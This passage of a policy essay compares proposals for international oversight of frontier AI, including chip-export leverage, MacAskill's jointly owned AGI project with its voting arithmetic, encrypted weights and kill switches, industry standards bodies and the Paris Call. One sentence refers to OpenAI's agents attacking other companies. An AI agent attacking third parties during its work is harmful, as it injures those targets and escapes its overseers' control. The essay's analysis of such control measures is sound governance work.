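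Belfield would enforce the system through a *Secure Chips Agreement*, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The default would therefore favour the agency. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, and new generations appear so quickly that a stockpile soon loses its value. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of where the chips are. Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would take longer from a chip moved to another continent.

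This leverage works mainly on importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States designs most of the best AI chips and leads the export controls the plan depends on. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but Belfield attributes their support for the present controls partly to their alliances with Washington. The plan would therefore help the United States apply common rules to other countries more than it would help them supervise an American developer. That might make the plan acceptable to Washington, but it weakens the case for the plan as a check on the dominant actor.

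Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an organisation that would certify states instead of companies. It would examine whether a country's own regulation of civilian AI met international standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Certified states would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states and could refuse to sell those states chips.

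Trade restrictions could put pressure on the United States because its developers sell worldwide. A large group of importing countries would have more leverage than the European Commission has alone. But they would have to do without American AI services and risk American tariffs, and each would be tempted to leave the restrictions to the others. The certifier would also depend on national regulators to learn what happened inside a company. Belfield's agency might do its own inspections, although he describes the two plans as differing in degree.

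### A joint project with an American majority

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to make other governments part-owners. His design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), borrows from Intelsat. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill describes the design as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

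The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build the models. Members would stop training models above 10<sup>27</sup> calculations outside the project unless it gave permission.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that complied with the rules, whether or not they joined. Companies, individuals and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals would have no vote.

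Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, what goals to give it and whether to release its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), need a two-thirds majority. If all the shares carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7% of the vote to pass a major decision. The other eight founders together would have barely enough to supply that. To block a major decision that the United States supported, other members would need more than 33.3 of their 48 percentage points, or about 69% of the non-American vote, almost the same proportion that Intelsat's other members needed in 1964.

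The American position could be even stronger, because some shares have no vote. MacAskill does not explain whether those shares still count towards the total. If they do not, the result depends on who owns the rest:

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the vote | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52.0% | No |
| All except 23% that companies and individuals have bought | 67.5% | Yes |
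| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

A second rule in MacAskill's summary would prevent this by requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to also agree to major decisions. Any four of the other founders could then block a decision, even though four of them would hold only 7.5% of the shares on average. But his draft treaty omits this rule, so adopting the treaty as drafted could leave the smaller founders in a much weaker position than the one described in the summary.

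The major decisions do not include training a model, so neither version lets the other founders stop the project from training one. They also do not include permitting a large model to be trained outside the project. The United States could apparently grant that permission to its own companies, as long as they accepted checks to confirm that the model could not automate much of AI research. The draft does not define deployment, so the founders could disagree about whether using a new model inside the project counts.

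### What shared control of the computers would add

A government that held the only data centres could ignore a vote it had lost. MacAskill therefore wants half of the project's computing power to be in founding countries other than the United States. If the United States broke the agreement, it could lose access to that half. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to a kill switch that could shut down the data centres.

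He would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a share of the key. Under a two-thirds rule, unlocking a model would take any six of the nine founders, so the United States would need five partners. This would turn the other founders' right to vote into effective control, because American officials could not use the weights if they ignored them.

MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible", which may be hard to meet. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy the model while it is running. Shutting down the data centre afterwards would not delete the copy. A switch that any of nine governments can use also creates a danger, since a hacker or a reckless leader could cut off a system that many countries had come to depend on.

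These safeguards would work best if the founders put them in place before the first important training run. By the time a model was valuable enough to seize, it would be too late to negotiate over where to build the data centres. MacAskill's draft postpones the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI shifted power as much as he fears, the other founders might have little left to bargain with by then.

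He gives several reasons why the United States might accept this arrangement. It would share the costs, which he thinks could reach $1 trillion for a single training run by the end of the decade. It would have priority access to scarce chips and could recruit foreign experts who might not want to work for a purely American project. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. He thinks American leaders would concede most if they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly. But that expectation would also make sole control more attractive, as Trump's remark about winning suggests. A government that thought it could control the whole project might not settle for a majority vote.

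### Buying shares or building a rival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler form of shared ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would continue to develop AI under national law, but people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Bostrom would add stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. He considers the model very imperfect but more practical than a new international organisation if AGI is close.

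The United States would have less reason to object, because its laws would still govern the companies. Foreign shareholders would gain a share of the profits and perhaps some seats on the board, but they could not have voted to overturn the export order of June 2026. Investors could refuse to buy new shares, which would hurt a company that needed money but not one with many other investors. The model therefore protects better against missing out on the benefits than against a dangerous decision.

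Countries without a leading developer could also build their own model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a plan for such countries to do this by pooling their resources. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar suggestion at the UN in September 2026. iNews24 reports that he wanted countries to combine money and computing power to develop an open model, because nobody wished to be a vassal of the great powers.

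A project like this would help oversight indirectly, without overseeing OpenAI or Anthropic itself. European regulators could threaten to restrict an American model more convincingly if European companies had a good alternative. The project could begin without American permission, but its members would still have to buy most of their advanced chips from American suppliers, and the United States could restrict those sales. They would also be adding another developer to the race.

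### What the industry has offered

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

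That last step would reverse the default, since a model without approval would stay off the American market. The companies cannot take this step by themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's board would include people from industry, the American government and the open-source community, but he did not propose seats for other governments. His plan would also apply to foreign models, though he did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs.

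By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something weaker, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

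The comparison with FINRA is misleading without that support. American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. Nobody has set out what the new authority could do to a company that failed a test or left. Tom Wheeler, a former American communications regulator, told TechCentral that international bodies for banking and money laundering worked because countries or banks that ignored them suffered real penalties.

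The companies have a reason to want rules that bind their competitors. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI all called for slower development, according to The Express Tribune. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not anyone else's. They suggest that laboratories first publish who has the power to stop a model, then give an outside supervisor that power by contract, and finally accept a law. Such a contract would go further than the access evaluators have now, but a company would have to sign it before knowing which decision it might lose control of.

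### The Paris Call

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

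The most useful promise is that developers will have mechanisms for shutting down models they control, "including during training and internal use". But they did not agree on what should trigger a shutdown, and no outsider can order one. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practice. The signatories saw value in better incident reporting and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as weak.

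In a later video message to the Barbados summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He suggested strengthening it by requiring companies to accept the principles before entering a market. If the signatory countries made this requirement law, they could deny market access to companies that refused. They would first have to replace phrases such as "where appropriate" with duties that a regulator could check.

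The table sets out how the proposals compare.

| Proposal | Who would hold the models and computers | If the overseer had not decided | What it or its members could withhold | Why the United States or the companies might agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Companies | Work would continue | Nothing specified | Trump has refused |
| Belfield's agency | Companies | No advanced chips for the importing state | Chips | The United States would keep its lead in chips |
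| Trager and colleagues' organisation | Companies | No certificate, so less trade | Markets and chips | To keep selling abroad |
| MacAskill's project | Contractors, in several countries | No deployment, but training could continue | Computers and pieces of the encryption | American majority, shared costs |
| Bostrom's investment model | Companies | Work would continue | New investment | American law would still apply |
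| Oxford plan | The participating countries | American developers unaffected | Purchases from American developers | Their consent is unnecessary |
| Hassabis's body | Companies | Release at first, later no American sales | The American market, later | More predictable releases |
| Standards Authority | Companies | Not settled | Perhaps certification | Companies would write the rules |
| Paris Call | Companies | Work would continue | Nothing yet | Few firm duties |

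### Delay, leaks and protection for incumbents

Trump objects to international control because the United States could lose its lead, and delay would matter in a close race. But a review before release delays sales while research continues, and a developer can prepare for the launch during the tests. A 30-day review would take up about a third of the three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model only if the developer stopped work in the meantime. Requiring approval before training could hold up the research itself, so the objection is strongest against proposals that would intervene most in development.

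An agreement that included China would slow both sides, but nobody has a convincing plan for getting one. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to begin without China. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. Copies of an AI model, however, are much harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

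Inspectors might also leak secrets, or spy. Belfield recalls that American drug companies fought inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. He would limit inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips, using methods that show whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. This would help detect an undeclared training run, but it would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were attacking other companies, because an inspector would have needed the test records. An overseer investigating such incidents will have to see secrets, and the risk of leaks grows with every government that receives its findings.

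Smaller developers worry that the largest companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. A high computing threshold would address part of this concern by exempting almost everyone else, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities. But a threshold would not stop the leading companies from choosing tests that suit their own products. Wheeler warned that a process limited to the companies solves their problems "while giving governments cover to appear to be doing something".

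MacAskill's project would protect incumbents the most, because it is meant to be a monopoly. He accepts that this could reduce innovation and make power easier to abuse, but argues that a monopoly would have time to slow down at dangerous moments. He also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any single member, since each would insist on checks against the others. This second argument depends on the other members being able to enforce those checks against a partner with 52% of the votes and half the computers.
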